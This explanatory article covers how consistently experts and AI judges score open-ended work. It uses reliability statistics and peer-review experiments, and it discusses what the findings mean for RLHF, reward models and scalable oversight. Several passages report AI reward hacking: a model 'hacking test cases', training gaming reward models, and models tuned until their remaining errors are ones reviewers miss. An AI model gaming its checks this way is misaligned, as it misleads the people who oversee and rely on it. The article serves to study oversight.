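# How reliably experts can judge the quality of open-ended work, and what that means for training and overseeing AI

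## What does it mean to verify work that has no answer key?

An open-ended task, such as writing an essay, a research paper or a treatment plan, has many acceptable outputs and no answer key. Someone therefore has to judge the quality of the work, and expert judges often disagree. Examiners, journal editors and hospitals have long faced this problem. AI developers now face it too, because they train language models partly on judgments of the models' output and people have to decide whether to trust what the models produce.

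A programmer can check a function that sorts names by running a test suite, a second program that gives the function a few hundred lists and compares each result with the correct order. The function either passes or fails, and the result will be the same on another machine. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for AI systems, sets a strict standard for such checks. The checking program should be almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. If two experts each wrote a checker from the task description alone, any answer that passed one should also pass the other. The guide tells readers to reject tasks like "make this game more fun".

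The other piece of work is a grant proposal. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), 42 scientists judged 25 real cancer-research proposals in four mock panels. All had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. In one panel, three specialists separately scored a proposal filed under the pseudonym Zhang, giving it 1, 5 and 3 on the NIH scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). After they discussed it, the scores became 2, 3 and 3, and the reviewer who had given the 5 said he had been too harsh. In each of the other three panels, three different reviewers' scores put the same proposal in the bottom half, so those panels never discussed it.

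### Scatter and systematic error

The test suite and the review panel are both verifiers. A verifier is any person, panel, model or procedure that scores an output or accepts or rejects it. One project can use several kinds. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, uses code tests for ten of its hundred tasks. For the other ninety it uses an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. The judge inspects the finished work and goes through a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, ruling on one short true-or-false statement at a time. This splits one large judgment into many small ones, but the model must still make each of them. A task passes only if every statement is true.

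Judges can make two kinds of error, which bathroom scales illustrate. A woman who weighs exactly 70 kilograms steps on one scale four times and reads 67, 72, 71 and 70. The readings scatter, but their average is right. Another scale shows 75 every time, so even a thousand readings would average five kilograms too high. The scatter is noise, which is unsystematic error that differs between judges or occasions. Averaging independent judgments reduces noise, and averaging four cuts its typical size in half. The constant five kilograms correspond to shared bias, the error that judges have in common, which averaging does not reduce. The Zhang reviewers' scores moved closer together after they talked, but the revised scores were no longer independent, so they don't count as three separate readings.

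Noise in human judgment has more structure than noise in a scale. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 134,991 grant reviews at four Norwegian funders, uses three categories from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between harsh and lenient reviewers. Pattern noise depends on the combination of reviewer and proposal. For example, one reviewer is consistently harder than colleagues on quantitative proposals, and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores a reviewer would give the same proposal on different days. A funder can correct for level noise by adjusting each reviewer's average. Pattern noise is harder to deal with, because the reviewer who is hard on quantitative proposals may have noticed something that the others missed.

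Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the things scored. It therefore depends on those things as well as on the judges. A scale whose readings vary by two kilograms can tell adults from toddlers but can't show whether last week's diet worked. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used 412 scientists' scores for 48 proposals to the NIH's main grant programme. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of about 0.2. Roughly a fifth of the variation in those averages reflected the proposals, and the rest came from which reviewers read them and from other factors. All 48 proposals eventually won funding in some version, so they probably differed less than a normal batch would, which lowers the estimate. Single-judge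 reliability, the reliability of one judge's score, is lower still. It equals the expected correlation between the scores of two interchangeable judges.

Validity is how closely scores track the quality that the judges set out to measure. It can be low even when reliability is acceptable. In the same data, reviewers were somewhat more consistent about the investigator than about the science, and Forscher and colleagues speculate that reviewers were counting earlier papers and grants. A panel that relied on such a count could report excellent agreement, but the scientist with the longer list may not have the better project. Validity also depends on reliability, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely.

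### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Most work lies somewhere between sorting names and judging proposals. Jan Leike, who researches alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts this idea and defines the two ends. A crisp task has clear criteria and verifiable success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. A single job can contain both kinds of task. Having an AI system search for ways to make another model misbehave looks crisp, since the model either misbehaves or does not, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to look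 for and how to interpret a long transcript.

People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. They also count writing among the fuzzy tasks on which people can give a model a dependable training signal. The long record of essay grading gives some reason to doubt that, or at least to ask how dependable the signal is.

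They worry more about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. A survey of experts in 1880 would have found a good deal of agreement, and polling more of them would not have exposed the bias because the whole field shared it.

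The label "hard to verify" also covers tasks that have little in common. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader, responding to the post, singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI to take those over much sooner than the rest. For example, whether a drug prolongs life has a definite answer, but finding it takes years and thousands of patients. More money would settle that question, but it would not settle which of two good essays is better.

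### What a verifier does in AI training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the reward. If a model writes sixteen solutions to a coding problem, the program tests each one and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If four pass, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each passing attempt then counts as 0.75 above average and each failing one as 0.25 below, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text like the passing attempts more likely and text like the failing ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of problems, and no person has to read any of the attempts. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write that RLVR has proved itself in mathematics and coding but has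 exposed a gap wherever a program cannot determine correctness. Even a program can be a poor verifier if its tests are incomplete. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay looking back on 2025, Leike recalls that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases". This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was supposed to represent.

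When no program can check an answer, developers use a judge instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the main model is trained on those predictions because nobody could hire enough people to read every attempt. The reward is therefore a prediction of what raters would like, which is itself only a guide to quality. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that developers cannot run this training for long before the model learns to game it. He also asked what an objective reward for summarising an article would even be. Developers have since turned to AI judges that use rubrics, which Chen and colleagues present as a way to extend reinforcement learning to fields without checkable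 answers. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and a person or model has to decide whether each answer meets them.

RLHF works only if raters can tell good work from bad, which becomes doubtful once a model's work is too long, too technical or too clever for them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Most proposals break a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other until the dispute narrows to a single step, and a person judges only that step. Bowkis and colleagues observe that some of the smaller judgments will themselves be fuzzy, so splitting up a judgment helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Progress has been slow. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his group at Anthropic spent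 a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without getting far. Their best guess at the reason was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning.

### Evidence from human professions

People have been verifying open-ended work for more than a century by marking exams, reviewing journal papers, judging competitions and assessing patients. Occasionally someone has asked several experts to judge the same exam script or patient separately, then compared their answers. The results matter to AI developers because human experts supply many of the labels developers use to train and test AI judges. The professions have also already tried the obvious ways to make judgments more reliable, such as detailed marking schemes, training for markers, extra judges and discussion.

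Grant applicants want to please reviewers, but an AI model can be adjusted over thousands of rounds of training until its work does please them. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors left after that kind of training to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reliability figures from human professions may therefore overstate how reliably AI output can be judged.

Experts can disagree about open-ended work for several reasons, only some of which are clearly mistakes. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a language model. When the researchers first read the proposals independently, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs, and a language model sorted the transcripts by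 the cause of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which are mistakes. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Somebody is presumably wrong in these cases, but nobody yet knows who. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently, and it is not obvious that anyone had made a mistake.

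These cases show the difference between three questions that people often confuse. The easiest to study is whether judges agree. An investigator can measure agreement without knowing the right answer, by giving the same work to several judges who do not confer. Whether the judges are right is harder to find out, because it requires a fact from outside the judging, such as a biopsy, a replication, or the project's results ten years later. A funding decision does not count, because it is another judgment.

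What a score means depends on whether the task has one right answer. Leike, in a talk published as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a ground truth that is "out there somewhere" but usually beyond reach, then says the same tasks "might not have one crisp, correct answer". It is hard to hold both views of a single task. If the three specialists who read the Zhang proposal were all estimating the same quantity, their average of 3 is probably a better estimate than one reviewer's score picked at random. If they wanted different things from research, the 3 is a compromise, and a hundred more reviewers would only give a more precise measure of average opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues add that very high agreement can be a bad sign if it means the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

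## How is agreement between judges measured, and what ceiling does it set?

The usual way to measure agreement treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = item quality + judge severity + residual

Say a judge gives an essay 62 out of 100. That score can be split into item quality, severity and a residual. Item quality is the average mark the essay would get from all the judges who might have read it. Severity, or level noise, is the judge's general tendency to mark high or low. The residual combines pattern noise and occasion noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that separating those two requires the same judge to score the same essay more than once.

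If the three parts are unrelated to each other, their variances add up. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Suppose the marks in a large batch of essays have a variance of 100, of which 34 comes from quality, 16 from severity and 50 from the residual. Single-judge reliability, written r, is the share that comes from quality:

r = 34 / (34 + 16 + 50) = 0.34

Two judges' marks correlate at the same 0.34, because they share only the essay's quality, which accounts for 34 of the 100 units of variance. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found an average of 0.34 for journal reviewers, so the value is realistic. Severity and residual together typically shift a mark by about 8 points (the square root of 66). An essay marked 62 could easily deserve a 50 or a 74.

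Differences in severity distort the ranking only when different judges mark different essays. If one panel marks the whole batch, a harsh judge lowers every essay's score equally and the ranking stays the same. Leaving severity out of the calculation gives 34/84, or 0.40, which statisticians call relative reliability. The 0.34 that includes severity is called absolute reliability. Forscher and colleagues calculated both for their grant reviewers and estimated that, for a proposal's significance, relative reliability would reach 0.5 with 17 reviewers and absolute reliability with 21. Journals and funders mostly send different submissions to different people, so the lower figure, absolute reliability, usually applies to them.

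The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates these ratios from a table of real scores. It has an absolute and a relative version, and a published ICC is hard to interpret if its authors don't say which one they used. An ordinary correlation coefficient isn't affected by differences in severity. If one judge always gives 20 points less than another, their scores have a correlation of 1, but at almost any pass mark they would disagree about which work passes.

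Generalizability theory applies the same method to more complicated designs. Suppose an examiner wants to know how well a student, or an AI model, writes in general. The choice of topic matters too, because some writers are unusually good on some topics. Say that 30% of the relevant variance comes from the writers, 30% from the match between writer and topic, 5% from the match between writer and judge, and 35% from everything else. One judge reading one essay gives a reliability of 0.30. Four judges reading the same essay raise it to 0.43, but one judge reading four essays on different topics raises it to 0.59. Even unlimited judges for the single essay would only raise it to 0.50, because they would all be judging the same performance. Anyone planning to test a model's writing can do this calculation before hiring judges.

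### Pass or fail

Many verifiers return a verdict instead of a mark. Percent agreement is the natural statistic for verdicts, but judges who pass almost everything will agree on most items even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Take two judges who give verdicts on the same 100 items:

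| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 85 | 7 |
| Judge A fails | 7 | 1 |

Suppose two judges each pass 92 of 100 items and agree on 86. If each had passed 92% of items at random, they would agree 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 85.3% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so here it is (0.86 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.007/0.147, or about 0.05.

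Many researchers find this result absurd. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, attributes it to the chance term, which is calculated as though the judges might be guessing on every item. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a formula of the same form but assumes that judges guess on only some items, choosing pass or fail with equal probability. When at least one of two judges guesses, they therefore agree half the time. Gwet estimates the share of items with guessing from how evenly the verdicts split, reasoning that random guesses would produce about as many fails as passes. This makes chance agreement 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. In the example, that is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, which gives an AC1 of 0.84.

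So the same table yields 0.05 or 0.84. On a widely used scale of verbal labels, 0.05 is "slight" agreement and 0.84 is "almost perfect", although the scale's designers made it only for kappa. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is actually the rate at which two unrelated judges would disagree. They imagine two judges who each fail ten of the same hundred items, but never the same item. The judges agree on 80 items, the fewest possible with those pass rates, yet AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. In Gwet's simulations, kappa was a third to three-fifths too low when 95% of cases were positive, while AC1 was almost exactly right. But Vach and Gerke point out that Gwet defined the "true" value in those simulations with the same model of guessing used to derive AC1.

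A calculation with Gwet's equations shows that the table above is what one would expect from two judges who are each right 92% of the time, on a batch in which 99.5% of the items are good. If the same judges rated a batch that was half good and half bad, their kappa would be 0.72. A low kappa on a lopsided batch is therefore weak evidence that the judges are bad, but much stronger evidence that nobody should rely on their fails. With so few bad items, nearly everything they failed would be a false alarm, and both judges failed only one of the 15 items that at least one of them failed. A kappa of 0.05 should therefore worry anyone who uses a verifier to catch rare bad work. The best remedy is to publish the whole table and test the judges on a batch with more failures.

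When judges use a graded scale, such as 1 to 5, plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 2 as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa increases the penalty with the distance between the two scores. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if the penalty is the squared distance, weighted kappa estimates the intraclass correlation (ICC), so agreement on graded scales is roughly comparable with agreement on marks.

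### What extra judges buy

Averaging the marks of several judges leaves the quality part alone and shrinks the rest. With k judges, the 34 units of quality variance stay and the 66 units of noise become 66/k. Three judges give 34/(34 + 22), or 0.61. In general the reliability of the average is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score from several judges. If a single judge's reliability is 0.34, averaging ten judges raises it to 0.84, and reaching 0.9 takes eighteen. Going from one judge to three adds 0.27, while going from ten to eighteen adds only 0.07.

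When r is lower, the number of reviewers needed becomes impractical. Forscher and colleagues' figure of 0.2 for three grant reviewers implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.08. By the formula, each proposal would then need 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, which is also their own estimate, and about 108 to reach 0.9.

The formula holds when judges are equally reliable, work separately, and are chosen anew for each item. If the extra judges are less reliable than the first ones, the true reliability is lower than the formula gives. If the same three people mark every essay and only the ranking matters, differences in their severity don't affect the result, and the reliability is 0.67 instead of the formula's 0.61. Judges who confer before scoring will agree more closely, but the formula no longer gives the reliability of their average, because each judge's mark is influenced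 by the others.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The score model defines quality as the average opinion of all possible judges. If every judge overrates long essays, that average is wrong, but the error still counts as quality under this definition, so shared bias raises measured reliability.

Suppose that of the 34 units attributed to quality, only 24 reflect how good the essays are and 10 reflect the judges' shared preference for longer essays. No one could detect this from their marks. The table shows the effect of adding judges, with and without this bias.

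| Number of judges | Reliability of their average | Correlation with true quality, no shared bias | Correlation with true quality, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

In the last column the correlation never gets past 0.84, however many people join the panel.

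In general, if each judge's error has variance V and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ, the error in the average of k judges has variance V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which falls towards ρV as k grows. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes a set of dependent sources as equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones. When all pairs correlate equally, that number is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the essay example ρ is 10/76, or 0.13, so even an infinite panel is equivalent to fewer than eight independent judges.

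Measuring ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, requires knowing when the judges are wrong, which is rarely possible with essays. Researchers have measured it for AI judges on questions that have reference answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and any number of similar judges equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model was right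 on 71.8%.

Judges' errors are correlated partly because all judges are more likely to get hard questions wrong. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people had disagreed about them. The grouping explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved (13.5% with finer groups). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

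Kohli also estimates that human panels on the same questions are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison favours people because the crowd's majority set the reference answers, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

Using better models as judges does not seem to make their errors more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten much weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to between three and four independent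 judges.

The effective number of judges shows how much a panel improves on one of its members, so a panel of mediocre judges can have a high effective number and still be less accurate than a panel of better ones. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

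Researchers who compare two AI systems sometimes pool all the judges' votes as if each were a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 questions and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they pooled the votes, but in only 52% when they correctly treated each question as one observation.

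### How well a perfect verifier would score

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing it with human experts. Imagine a verifier that reports the exact quality of every essay, and compare it with one expert's marks. The verifier's output has a variance of 34 and the expert's marks have a variance of 100. What they share is the quality, again 34. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

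34 / (√34 × √100) = √0.34 = 0.58

Two experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.34 because both contain noise. A verifier that makes no mistakes would agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does, but the correlation would still be only √r, or about 0.58, because the expert's ratings are noisy.

A verifier's correlation with one expert's marks understates how well it tracks true quality, an effect called attenuation. If it correlates with true quality at v, it will correlate with one expert's marks at v√r, which is 0.58v here. Dividing by 0.58 corrects for this, so a verifier that correlates at 0.50 with single experts correlates at 0.86 with true quality, about as well as the average of five or six experts would. Comparing the verifier with the average of several experts also raises the ceiling, to 0.78 for three experts and 0.92 for ten.

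Each of these steps depends on the experts' errors being unrelated to the verifier's. If one expert marked the entire batch, differences in severity between experts no longer matter, and the ceiling rises to √0.40, or 0.64. A verifier trained on that expert's old marks can exceed even this ceiling by learning the expert's personal tastes, without getting any better at recognising good essays.

Shared bias is a worse problem because it can make a biased verifier agree with experts more than a perfect one does. In the example where ten units of variance come from a preference for length, the perfect verifier's correlation with an expert is only √0.24, or 0.49. A verifier that combines the experts' good judgment with their preference for length reaches 0.58. A developer who chose between the two by their correlation with experts would pick the biased one, and collecting more expert marks would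 only make that choice more certain.

### From agreement to accuracy

For pass-or-fail verdicts the same reasoning gives a rule for turning agreement into accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 75% of items, each is right about 85% of the time. Agreement of 60% corresponds to 72% accuracy, and agreement of 90% corresponds to 95% accuracy. This relationship is another form of the √r rule. Gwet shows that when half the items are good and the judges agree on a fraction a of them all, kappa equals 2a − 1, and the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth is the square root of kappa.

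When agreement is close to 50%, a small change in it makes a large difference to the accuracy this formula gives. The ten AI safety researchers agreed on 53% of their first choices between research proposals. If each pair had a better proposal, the formula implies that each researcher would be right 62% of the time. Had they agreed on 50%, their implied accuracy would be 50%. A three-point difference in measured agreement can easily be luck, so low agreement is weak evidence of how accurate the judges are.

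The calculation needs several assumptions, and they do not all fail in the same direction.

- **The judges do better than chance.** The equation has a second solution. Two judges who are right only 15% of the time also agree on 75% of items, and agreement alone can't rule this out.
- **Their errors are independent.** If judges tend to be wrong on the same items, true accuracy is lower than the formula gives. Two judges who shared every mistake would agree perfectly at any level of accuracy. If they tend to be wrong on different items, accuracy is higher, but only slightly. In every disagreement at least one judge is wrong, so with 75% agreement their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%.
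- **They are as good at passing good work as at failing bad work.** If they are not, accuracy is again lower. Judges who pass all the good items and catch bad ones half the time, in a batch that is half bad, agree on 75% of items and are right on 75%.
- **They are equally skilled.** When they are not, their average accuracy is a little higher than the formula gives. One judge at 95% and another at 78% also agree 75% of the time.
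- **There are only two possible verdicts.** With more, judges who are wrong can be wrong in different ways, so they agree less often for a given accuracy. Agreement of 75% then implies about 86%.

Shared mistakes and lopsided ones cause the large errors in this estimate, and both make experts look more accurate than they are, so it is safer to read the 85% as an upper estimate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) proves an upper bound for any number of categories. If one annotator being right makes another more likely to be right, their average accuracy is at most √a, which is 87% here.

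### Can a verifier agree with experts more than they agree with each other?

A good verifier should agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two experts each judge 85% of yes-or-no items correctly and their errors are independent. They would agree with each other on about 75% of items. A perfect verifier would agree with each of them on 85%, and a verifier that was right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with each on about 82%.

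A model can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, though many researchers have believed that agreement between annotators is the most any model can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in well-known papers, university lectures and textbook slides, and tested it with a simulation. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, each with a good deal of randomness, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at 0.35. The model had learned which class was more likely for each kind of item and applied this without the annotators' randomness. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems whose performance exceeded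 the agreement between their annotators.

The model kept its advantage across many settings, including ones where the two annotators set the boundary between the classes in different places. It could lose the advantage when the annotators used information the model did not have. This is a serious limitation for open-ended work, where an expert reading a research proposal may know, for example, that a similar project failed five years ago. A verifier without that information can fall well short of the experts, however consistent it is.

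Disagreement between experts therefore limits what we can show by comparing a verifier with expert labels, but not how good the verifier can be. The comparison multiplies every difference in accuracy between verifiers by 2p − 1, where p is the experts' accuracy. If experts are right 85% of the time, a verifier that is five points more accurate than another will agree with them only 3.5 points more often. If they are right 62% of the time, the gap is 1.2 points, which is too small to detect with most test sets. More accurate labels preserve more of the difference. A majority vote of three 85%-accurate experts is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, and less often if they are not.

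Researchers can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than its average annotator without knowing any true answers. Xu and colleagues compare the √a limit on the average annotator's accuracy with the rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' combined label. They prove that this rate is a lower limit on the model's accuracy, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats that mistake. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. On a standard set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' upper limit was 87.9% and the best model's lower limit was 91.9%. On a task of grading film reviews into five levels of enthusiasm, the annotators' upper limit was 66.0% and the best model's lower limit was only 59.1%,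 so the comparison doesn't show which was more accurate.

Xu and colleagues found that their condition held for pictures of coloured shapes, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape. But people and an image-recognition program are unlikely to miscount the same shapes, whereas a language model trained on human ratings is likely to repeat the raters' mistakes. If it does so often enough, the condition fails, and the model can pass the test as better than its annotators when it has only learned to make their most common errors.

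## How consistent are scientific peer reviewers?

Journals usually send a manuscript to two or three reviewers who work separately, so their archives hold independent judgments of thousands of manuscripts. Bornmann and colleagues pooled 48 studies of such judgments, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of 0.34 they found summarises 44 coefficients that were either ICCs or correlations. Another 26 coefficients were kappas, which averaged only 0.17. The two averages are closer than they look, because an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't record how far a paper was from the threshold for acceptance. If two reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, correlate at 0.27 and put half the papers above the threshold, the kappa of their verdicts is 0.17.

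The 0.34 is probably too high. Larger studies reported lower agreement, with an expected reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication bias, since small studies with unremarkable results may never be published. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported higher agreement, which is a reason to trust their results less. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. However, one technical choice made the estimate lower. To pool 35 ICCs with nine correlations, they took the square root of each ICC and then squared the resulting average. That understates the nine correlations, because a correlation between two reviewers is already an estimate of reliability without being squared.

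Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed with each other no more than reviewers in the social sciences did. Hiding the authors' names also made no detectable difference to agreement, but only three of the coefficients came from journals known to hide them.

### Two committees for the same paper

Authors care less about how closely two reviewers' scores correlate than about whether another set of reviewers would have reached the same decision. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), only two experiments have measured this directly. Both took place at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Conferences in this field do much of what journals do in others.

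Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Each paper had at least three reviewers in each group, plus an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both groups accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The groups disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%.

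Seven years later, a new group of chairs repeated the experiment with more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. This time the area chairs did not know which papers had a duplicate.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee does not accept |
|---|---|---|
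| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee does not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in 2014, so rerunning the conference would have replaced about half the programme. Rejections looked more consistent, since the other committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that one rejected, but committees that reject 77% of papers will agree on most rejections by chance alone.

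Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would split on 35.1% of them. The real committees split on 23.0%, which Beygelzimer and colleagues describe as a 35% improvement over chance. That number is Cohen's kappa under another name, because kappa can also be written in terms of disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) = 1 − 23.0/35.1 = 0.35

The 2014 table gives 0.33. So growth had not made the process visibly less consistent, though the first experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first one accepted.

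The kappa of 0.35 slightly overstates how consistent the committees were. The 580 papers in the bottom corner include 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, and kappa is 0.31. Authors mostly withdrew when both sets of reviews were bad, so the true value probably lies between 0.31 and 0.35. A smaller distortion may have made the committees look less consistent than they were. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, but only two of those papers were accepted.

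Area chairs had also marked which of their recommendations could go either way. If disagreements involving these recommendations count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. That figure isn't comparable to the 35.1%, because the looser definition of agreement would also reduce the disagreement expected by chance.

Agreement was even lower on narrower questions. In 2014 the reviewers also judged whether each paper might have a major impact, and the two committees' average answers correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.55 for overall quality. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common (a kappa of about 0.11).

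### From a committee to a single reviewer

In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. This is the reliability of a committee's average, and the Spearman–Brown formula can be turned round to find the reliability of one reviewer:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Here R is the committee's reliability and k is the number of reviewers per committee, which Beygelzimer and colleagues do not state. Huang counted the public reviews from that year and found an average of 3.88 per paper, most often four. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses 298 of the duplicated papers, which received 2,319 reviews, an average of 3.9 per paper from each committee. With four reviewers, r is 0.25, and with three it would be 0.31. A reviewer for a leading conference is thus about as reliable as a reviewer for a journal.

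The correlation of 0.58 also explains why half the programme would change. If the committees' scores follow a bell curve, a committee that accepts 22.7% of papers must set its cutoff 0.75 standard deviations above the average. The typical accepted paper scores 1.33 standard deviations above average with the committee that accepts it, partly because it happened to get favourable reviewers. With a different committee, its expected score is 0.58 × 1.33, or 0.77, which is almost exactly at the cutoff, so it has about an even chance of being accepted. The full calculation predicts that the committees will split on 22% of papers, with a kappa of 0.36. The correlation of 0.58 and the kappa of 0.35 therefore describe the same amount of agreement.

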